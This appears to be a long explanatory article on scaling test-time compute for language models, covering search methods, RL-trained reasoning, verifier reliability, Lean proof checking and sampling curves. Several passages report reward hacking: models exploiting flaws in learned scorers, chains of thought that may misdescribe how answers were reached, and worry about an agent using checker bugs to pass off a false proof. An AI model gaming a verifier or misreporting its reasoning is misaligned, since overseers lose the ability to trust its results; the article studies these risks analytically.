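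Their method, PlanSearch, therefore searches over ideas. The model first writes three to six observations about the problem. The system then forms every set of zero, one or two observations, so four observations give 11 sets. For each set, the model derives further observations, and the system combines those in turn. The model turns each resulting set into a plan, writes a second plan assuming the first is wrong, and then writes a program for each plan. This usually yields 300 to 400 programs per problem.

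With 200 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6% of recent contest problems with repeated sampling and 77.0% with PlanSearch. PlanSearch often lowered the success rate on a single attempt, because it spreads the attempts over more ideas, including bad ones. Filtering the attempts with the public example tests made up for this, and 20 submissions then did as well as 200 without the filter.

PlanSearch barely helped o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length, raising its score with 200 attempts from 90.8% to 91.3%. The high starting score only partly explains the small gain, because PlanSearch solved about half of the problems that Sonnet had missed with repeated sampling, but only about one in twenty of those that o1-mini had missed. Perhaps o1-mini was already exploring different ideas in its chain of thought.

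### Why text is harder to search than a board game

A Go player has at most 362 options, including a pass. A language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and a solution may be more than 1,000 tokens long, according to *Dynamic decomposition Improves Inference Scaling (DISC)*, a talk at the NeurIPS conference. There are about 130,000 possible sequences of two Go moves and about ten billion of two tokens. Most of those token sequences are nonsense or say the same thing in different words, so the search needs steps larger than a single token, but text has no natural unit equivalent to a move.

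Judging unfinished text is even harder. Every game of Go ends with a clear result, and self-play supplied AlphaGo Zero with millions of them. But how good half a proof looks may be a poor guide to whether it will lead to a correct result. If a search relies on poor evaluations, it will cut off good branches and spend compute on bad ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into both problems when it built R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Monte Carlo tree search among the approaches that did not work, because the space of token sequences was too large and DeepSeek could not get a network to value partial answers reliably enough. This was one company's experience with one design, and later work has found ways around parts of the difficulty.

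DISC judges an unfinished solution by the scores of complete solutions that start with it. It first writes several complete solutions, scores them, and takes the first part of the best one as a possible new beginning. It then writes and scores more solutions from that beginning. If their scores suggest better odds of beating the best result so far, DISC commits to the new beginning, and otherwise it tries a shorter one. It therefore takes shorter steps where the problem is difficult. DISC reports gains of 5 to 10% over other methods on programming and mathematics at almost every compute budget. In its simplest form it cannot undo a commitment, and a version with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps several beginnings open, did better.

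Another way to shrink the tree is to search only at a few decisive points. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pauses a model at each paragraph break and compares a short list of words that could open the next paragraph, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". Two small learned functions estimate whether each word leads towards a correct answer and how much progress it makes. Across four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.5 for one with 7 billion, while the answers became about 22% shorter. Answers could use at most 4,096 tokens, though, so some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing within that limit.

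### Learning to search within one chain of thought

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made it standard to train the model itself to try, check and abandon ideas in its chain of thought, with no outside program managing a tree. Of the 37 reasoning models that Pan and colleagues list, only eight use any form of tree search. They count o1 among the eight, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it uses tree search. DeepSeek published its method in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

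DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model, which had learned only to continue text. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, which it checked against a known result or by running tests. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a trained network to score the reasoning, because models had learned to exploit such a network's mistakes during large-scale training.

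Each answer then receives an advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question.

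This reward has no term for checking or backtracking, yet R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as it learned to check results and try alternatives. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

A chain of thought handles failure differently from a tree search. The model explores one branch at a time and returns to an earlier step by writing a new continuation, with the failed attempt still in the text. This uses tokens and time, and a wrong idea can keep influencing what follows. But the model can work out why an idea failed and use that in the next attempt, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search passes back only numbers. The model can also choose how large a step to take and when to check it, so nobody has to define what counts as a move in text.

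Long chains of thought are now normal for hard problems. By the end of its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. The model behind GenCorrect later averaged more than that per program. Search outside the model is still used, but now mostly to choose among long chains and restart them rather than to direct each step.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Reinforcement learning clearly makes models better at solving problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it lets them solve problems the base model could not, or only makes them more likely to find solutions the base model could already find.

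Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave each model many attempts per problem, up to 1,024 in some tests, and measured pass@k. The trained models scored higher when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models matched and then exceeded their scores. With 128 attempts, a base model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of problems than its trained version did.

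An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises the pass rate to 60% on 70 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42 problems on average, up from five for the base model. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model only 70. The base model overtakes the trained one at around 24 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern during one training run, in which accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Wang and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that some models tuned to follow instructions also solved fewer problems than their base versions when both had many attempts.

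Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains for the hardest mathematics problems because lucky guesses might explain correct answers there. The base model had produced valid reasoning for five out of six of the AIME problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to get a program through a full set of tests. Raising the randomness of the trained models to match the base models closed only part of the gap. The claim that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models is less secure, since its most direct test covered only two problems.

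They found that distillation, in which one model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard training and suggests that it arises because the problems that would require new reasoning are the ones the model never solves, which leaves no successful chain to reinforce. With 16 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of one in a thousand gives no training signal 98% of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past its base model's limit. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search during training to overcome a bottleneck in the standard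 method.

Reinforcement learning can create abilities from almost nothing. In Go, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and went on to find corner sequences that professionals had not known. But it had two advantages over a language model learning mathematics. First, its search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and added random noise so that it might try any move. Second, self-play guaranteed a learning signal, because one side won every game, however badly both played.

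The dispute partly depends on what counts as an ability. A base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. Long problems make it even harder to say what the base model can already do. In the 20-line example, training that raised each line's chance of being right from one half to 95% would raise the whole program's chance from about one in a million to 36%. The base model could already write each line, but a test with 1,024 attempts would be unlikely to find the whole program.

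Results for o1-mini suggest that training can raise the limit substantially. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it solved 69.5% of the contest problems in one attempt, while GPT-4o solved 60.6% in 200 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not said which base model o1-mini came from or what else went into its training. Yue and colleagues' evidence strongly supports amplification in the training methods of early 2025, but they studied openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training, such as today's, would change the outcome.

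### What the written reasoning reveals about the search

A tree search leaves an exact record, since the program stores every position it evaluated and how often it returned to each move. A chain of thought is less reliable evidence of how a model searched. The model does use the text, because erasing it ruins the answer. But R1-Zero's training rewarded only the final answer and the format, so it did not penalize reasoning that misdescribed how the model reached the answer. A model may also compare some options within a single forward pass and write down only the one it chose.

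Developers also try to make the reasoning readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often at one point in training. In one solution it stopped partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek took this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. Yet Yue and colleagues found long, reflective chains of reasoning among the base models' correct answers too, so training may have made an existing behavior more frequent.

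Such words influence what a model does next. When Ling and colleagues let a larger model choose only the first token of each of a smaller model's steps, 2.9% of the text, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 6.2% on average. But many of the checks that these words introduce seem to achieve little. In the same study, the NoWait method, which suppresses such words, shortened the answers of two models by 17% and 14%. Average accuracy stayed the same for one and rose by 1.4 points for the other, although the 4,096-token limit again favoured shorter answers.

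A model's actions can be better evidence than the text it writes. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a task in which the player combines elements to discover new ones and every attempt is recorded. R1 came close to human performance and repeated old combinations less often than conventional language models did. But it made more failed new attempts than people or o1 did, and no more successful ones.

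## Checking candidates: what a verifier must do

A system that tries many ideas, in a tree or in a chain of thought, has to tell the good ones from the bad. AlphaCode ran its programs on example tests, and the Energy-Based Transformer compared the energies of its candidates. For such methods to work, recognising a right answer has to take less computation than producing one, or succeed more often.

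A system can also find a right answer and fail to choose it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct made many attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems and found a right answer to 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

Verifiers differ in how they let wrong answers through. The table runs roughly from the most reliable to the least.

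| Verifier | What it checks | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof obeys the rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the intended one, or the checker has a bug |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the right outputs on chosen inputs | The program fails only on inputs that nobody tested |
| Majority agreement | Whether many attempts reach the same answer | Many attempts make the same mistake |
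| Trained scorer of final answers | Whether a finished answer resembles right ones | A wrong answer has the features that the scorer learned to reward |
| Trained scorer of steps | Whether one step of a solution looks sound | A step looks sound but contains an error or leads nowhere |
| The model judging itself | Whether the model still accepts its answer on review | The misunderstanding that caused the mistake also hides it |

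There are two kinds of trained scorer, called outcome reward models and process reward models. How verification methods rank in reliability can change from task to task. A thorough test suite for a small program is nearly as good as a proof, while a few careless tests may be worse than a majority vote among candidate answers.

### False acceptances on hard problems

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a problem has a 1% pass rate, 100,000 attempts contain 1,000 right answers and 99,000 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 1,000 right answers and 4,950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 17% of the time. At a 0.1% pass rate, it accepts 100 right answers and 4,995 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 2% of the time. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the harder problem produces about ten times as many wrong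 answers for each right one.

In general, if the verifier accepts a share t of right candidates and a share f of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted candidates that are right is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

where p is the pass rate. Drawing more candidates does not change this proportion. Iyengar proves that a system which submits a random accepted candidate succeeds with a probability equal to this proportion times the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For the problem with a 1% pass rate, the results are as follows.

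| Attempts | Chance that a right answer is among them | Chance that the system submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 16.8% |

Sampling beyond a hundred attempts achieves nothing. If 1% of attempts are correct, the verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for 90% of accepted answers to be right. If 0.1% are correct, it can accept only about one in 9,000. A system that moves on to harder problems therefore needs stricter checks as well as more attempts.

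Rejecting right answers does less harm, because the system can usually generate more candidates. A strict verifier that accepts only half of the right answers, but just one wrong answer in a thousand, would raise the 17% figure to 83%, though the system would need about twice as many attempts. The exception is a system with no attempts left. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes faults in real software, where a language model estimated how likely each fix was to be correct. When the agent had one attempt per fault and discarded any fix the verifier rated below 50%, its success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

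### The ceiling on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for ordinary software tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, each with an extended version that has many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check which accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

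Weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to write programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For several models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not have matched a single GPT-4o attempt however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that models can reach by writing more programs.

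A weak model's accepted programs can be wrong more often than a strong model's even when the tests catch a far larger share of its mistakes. In Iyengar's figures for 17 models, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. But a strong model writes few wrong programs, and they tend to be nearly correct. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes. If every right program passes, accepted programs are right 97% of the time for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. The weak model's ceiling is then below the strong model's 90% on a single attempt.

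Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does damage. They counted an accepted right program as a gain of 1, an accepted wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no accepted program as 0. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so programs accepted later are for harder tasks and are more likely to be wrong. If the loss from a wrong program is c times the gain from a right one, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% for a loss of 4. In a contest that doesn't penalize wrong submissions, the system can keep trying.

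People wrote the tests in this study, and the models are now old. Newer models solve most such tasks on the first attempt, but the same arithmetic applies to problems that are still hard for them.

### Asking for a second opinion

Requiring an answer to pass two checks would filter out many more wrong answers if the checks erred independently, but verifiers seldom do. With independent errors, two checks that each accept 5% of wrong answers would both accept only 0.25% of them. On the problem with a 1% pass rate, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%.

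Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these figures to 96% and 53%, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further verdicts mostly repeated the same mistake.

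The same procedure worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using nine verdicts instead of one cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%, and with 64 candidates per question the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar shows that extra verdicts lower the ceiling on a problem exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Developers can only find out whether this happens by testing their judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

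### Candidates that exploit a scorer

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. These systems need a scorer that gives its very highest scores to correct answers, and a scorer that is good on average may not do this.

Suppose a system returns the candidate with the highest score, and that 20% of candidates are right and score high, 79% are wrong and score low, and 1% are wrong but score highest because they have some feature that the scorer overrates. The system is right 20% of the time with one attempt and 81% of the time with ten. With a hundred attempts, at least one overrated candidate is probably present, and success falls to 37%. With five hundred, it falls below 1%. This happens even though no candidate was designed to deceive the scorer, because a longer search is more likely to include an overrated candidate, which the system then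 selects for its score.

Results from real scorers are milder than this example. Weaver, a method that combines many weak verifiers into one score, picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems when choosing from 4 to 64 candidates. Selection by language-model judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, however, Weaver's top-scored candidate was right only about 43% of the time, less often than one accepted by a single judge. Sets of 64 are also too small to reveal rare exploits, because a flaw that appears in one candidate in a thousand would turn up in about 6% of such sets. Stroebl and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that ranking by trained scorers stops improving as the number of samples grows.

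Training against a scorer is riskier than sampling. Training rewards the generator for answers the scorer overrates, so it produces more of them. Sampling leaves the generator unchanged, so these answers don't become more common. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided trained scorers of reasoning for R1-Zero.

Two of Iyengar's other findings show how a scorer can look better or worse than it is. With 16 of 19 trained scorers, a 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than an 8-billion-parameter model's did. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the pattern disappeared. The scorers had given the larger model's answers higher scores overall. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the threshold whenever they change the generator, but they can't make this adjustment with a pass-or-fail test suite.

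The software agent's verifier scored a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time when the fixes could be for different faults, but only 75% of the time when they were for the same fault. Part of its apparent skill came from recognising easy faults, which doesn't help it choose between two fixes for the same fault.

### Checking single steps

A step scorer judges each step of a solution as the model produces it. False acceptances do much less harm this way than when a verifier judges only whole solutions. In the earlier example of a 20-line program with a one-half chance of getting each line right, a verifier that accepts every right line and 5% of wrong ones makes 38% of the finished programs correct. If it judged only whole programs, with the same error rate, about one accepted program in 52,000 would be correct, because right programs are much rarer than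 right lines.

In practice, partial solutions are harder to judge than complete ones. Checking every step also takes many more calls to the verifier, which may be a large model or a slow program.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a way to ration verifier calls. The generator proposes each step as a structured operation, such as a substitution with named variables. Simple rules first discard steps that use undefined symbols or contradict known constraints, without calling the verifier. A small network then ranks the remaining steps by how likely they are to be worth checking, and the system sends only the top few to the verifier. The network cannot approve a step, so its mistakes can waste calls or delay a good step but cannot let a bad one through. On competition mathematics, the method was more accurate than majority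 voting, beam search and choosing the best of several full solutions, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

Qu's formula checks more steps when the network's scores are widely spread. The reasoning for this is less clear, because Qu also argues that checking is most valuable when many candidates have similar scores, which is when the formula assigns fewer checks. The reduction in compute may come mainly from the ranking and the rules that need no extra compute. Qu adds that in earlier work, searches that looked several steps ahead with a step scorer sometimes did worse than using the same compute on complete solutions.

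### Proof checkers and the mathematics of autumn 2026

A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check. In Lean, the most widely used such language among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. A bug-free proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a search that uses one doesn't face the kind of ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe. The search can run for any length of time, and the first proof that passes can be trusted.

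On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

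The certificate covers four points: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows why the statement needs checking. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and nobody could prove it. A misstatement that was true and easy would be more dangerous, since a system could prove it and seem to have solved the original problem.

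The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, but other results are harder to judge. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions just to confirm what the system had proved in the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups.

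Kernels can also have bugs. In 2026, AI models became good enough at finding bugs to uncover several in Lean's checkers within a short time. People worried that an agent might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical, having seen no agent try it unprompted, but still supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes two remaining assumptions: that the set theory behind the proof is consistent, and that the software that compiles and runs con-leche has no relevant bug. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which is somewhat circular, so several independent checkers were also run on the Riemann proof, and all accepted it.

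Checking the proof took very little time compared with finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker finished in under 28 minutes, though compiling the code took longer. Five days later, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it after five hours.

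Much less is known about the search. The timeline begins on 6 October, according to Alpöge's announcement on alpo.ge, and ends on 16 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogy. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, in areas where Alpöge had little expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

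Alpöge has not disclosed how much compute he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, and his timeline does not count the failed attempts. The proof therefore shows what search can achieve with a near-perfect check, but we cannot calculate a pass rate or the compute per success. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a mathematician's blog post, Persiflage (2026) credits some mixture of Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more compute, but does not know the proportions.

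A valid proof may also explain very little. Lean had confirmed that the theorem was true before anyone understood why. Rubinstein's readable guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

### Work with no agreed check

No program can certify that an essay is good or that a research direction is promising. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. Neither view settles how far a learned verifier can replace a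 definite test.

A learned verifier can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose one draft in five is good, and a verifier trained on readers' ratings accepts 90% of good drafts and 20% of poor ones. An accepted draft is then good 53% of the time instead of 20%. This works for essays because good drafts are usually more common than correct random attempts at a difficult proof. Accepting a mediocre essay also does less harm than missing a bug in a bank's software, and the reader can ask for another essay.

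The main objection to scoring essays is that nobody can measure the scorer's errors with confidence. Iyengar's method estimates how often the verifier is wrong from a sample of candidates with known right answers. The nearest equivalent for essays is a set of opinions, and readers disagree. Agreement among several AI judges is weak evidence that a score is right, because even in mathematics, where the right answer is well defined, many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges.

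Research judgement is also hard to check because it may take months or years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing. Even in the Riemann search, Lean could check only what Alpöge and Claude had already worked out in detail. They could not use it in October to decide which of their half-formed ideas deserved another week. A network could learn from how past projects turned out, but the most valuable ideas may look least like earlier successes.

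Learned verifiers are therefore safest for discarding poor drafts and choosing among a few good ones, and much less safe for picking the highest score out of thousands, where their errors accumulate. Developers can check for this problem by having people read the top-ranked drafts from searches of different lengths without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising while readers rate the drafts lower, the search has begun to exploit the verifier's errors.

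## How much more thinking improves the answer to one problem

With a perfect verifier, extra attempts at a problem can only help. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula from the bat-and-ball example. At a pass rate p of 2%, that chance is 2% with one attempt, 51% with 35 attempts and 87% with 100.

The marginal value of an attempt is the expected gain from making it. Before any attempts are made, the expected gain from attempt k + 1 is p(1 − p)^k, where p is the pass rate, because that attempt matters only if the first k all fail. At a 2% pass rate, the first attempt adds two percentage points to the chance of success and the hundredth adds about a quarter of a point. For any small p, reaching a 90% chance of success takes about 22 times as many attempts as reaching a 10% chance.

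### Why benchmark scores rise so steadily

The chance of solving a single problem therefore rises from near zero to near one over a fairly narrow range of attempts. Yet benchmark scores often rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts over a much wider range, as AlphaCode's did from a thousand programs to a million. This can happen because the problems in a benchmark have very different pass rates.

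Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems, ten at each of five pass rates: 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The table compares it with one whose 50 problems all have a pass rate of 1%.

| Attempts per problem | Expected number solved, mixed pass rates | Expected number solved, all at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 31.7 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 37.3 | 50.0 |
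| 100,000 | 46.3 | 50.0 |

On the mixed benchmark, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts makes another ten problems solvable. The score therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but each additional ten problems takes ten times as much compute as the ten before.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured such curves with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using models that are now long out of date. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems to 7.1%. On bugs in real software, 250 attempts raised another model's score from 15.9% to 56%, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Pythia-160M, which is tiny even by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics, though some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since the answers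 are often small whole numbers.

These figures are pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. When voting or a trained scorer selected one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to each mathematics problem, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves followed a formula in which the negative logarithm of the share solved shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

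−log(share solved) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the left-hand side, which means the share solved rises to its square root. A model that starts by solving 10% of problems would solve 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% after successive tenfold increases. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards the top.

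The formula is puzzling because the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power of k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the exponential fall on individual problems and proved that the benchmark's curve can follow the formula only if enough problems have tiny pass rates. Near zero, the density of problems with pass rate p must be proportional to p^(b − 1). If b is 0.3, each tenfold range of pass rates contains about half as many problems as the range above it, so each tenfold increase in attempts solves fewer additional problems than the last.

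Schaeffer and colleagues also explained an exception. In a study of attempts to trick models into answering harmful requests, the success rate against one model rose faster than the formula allows. That model answered every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise.

We therefore can't infer much about any one problem from a steady benchmark curve. Someone with a single problem may already be past the range where more attempts help, or far short of it. The pass rate may also be zero. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on the programming contests failed all the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. After that many failures on a problem, the pass rate is probably below about 0.03%, but we can't tell whether it is very small or zero.

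### One long attempt or many short ones

A system can also use extra compute to make each attempt longer, as OpenAI's o1 did. o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*.

Whether it is better to continue an attempt or start again depends on why attempts fail. If an attempt ends before the work is finished, more attempts of the same length will fail too. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But if an attempt fails because it began with a bad idea, starting again may help more than continuing.

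Separate attempts can also run at the same time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that, on a set of mathematics problems, longer single attempts used tokens more efficiently, but many parallel attempts with a majority vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how the best method changes with a problem's difficulty. They gave 500 competition mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted them into five difficulty levels by the model's pass rate, estimated from 2,048 attempts at each problem.

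The first experiment compared three ways of using a step scorer, with budgets of up to 256 answers per problem. The simplest, best-of-N, generates complete answers, adds up the scores of those that agree, and picks the answer with the highest total. Beam search scores each step as the model writes it, keeps the best partial solutions and continues each in several ways. Lookahead search also generates a few steps ahead before scoring, which takes more compute.

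Beam search did much better than best-of-N on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. The results varied with difficulty:

- On the two easiest levels, larger budgets made beam search worse. It seemed to be exploiting the scorer's mistakes, for example with solutions that ended in repetitive steps or were only one or two steps long.
- On the third and fourth levels, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N.
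- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used.

Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its answers, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Accuracy improved gradually over as many as 64 revisions, even though the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones. To limit this, the system chose an answer from the whole sequence by vote or by score instead of returning the last one. Revision then did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. Using all the compute for revision worked best on easy problems, while dividing it between revisions and independent attempts worked best on harder ones. We would expect this if a first answer to an easy problem is usually nearly right, while a hard problem may need a different approach.

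Choosing the best method for each difficulty level matched or nearly matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute, using 16 answers instead of 64 for search and 64 instead of 256 for revision. These figures leave out the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest search budget. The result therefore shows how much compute a system could save if the difficulty of each problem were already known. Measuring difficulty with the scorer's ratings instead of the correct answers gave similar levels, but still needed all 2,048 attempts.

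### What more training or a larger model is worth

A developer could instead spend the extra compute on a larger model. Snell and colleagues estimated training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and the compute for answering as 2N per token written. A model with M times as many parameters takes M times as much compute both to train and to run. If the developer keeps the small model and uses the same total, its compute for answering can grow by a factor of

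M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model would ordinarily write over its lifetime, divided by the number of tokens it trained on. Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger, at three values of R.

| R | Factor by which the small model's answering compute can grow |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The factor is large for a model that people use little, because the compute saved in training is divided among relatively few answers. The small model with extra test-time compute generally did better than the large one on easy and medium problems, or with light use, but the large model was often the better choice on hard problems, or with heavy use. The large model gave only one answer to each problem, so the comparison does not cover a large model that also searches.

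The benefit of making more attempts also depends on the subject. Brown and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, giving each the same compute. In mathematics, the smaller model found right answers to more problems because it could make more attempts. In programming contests, the larger model was almost always better.

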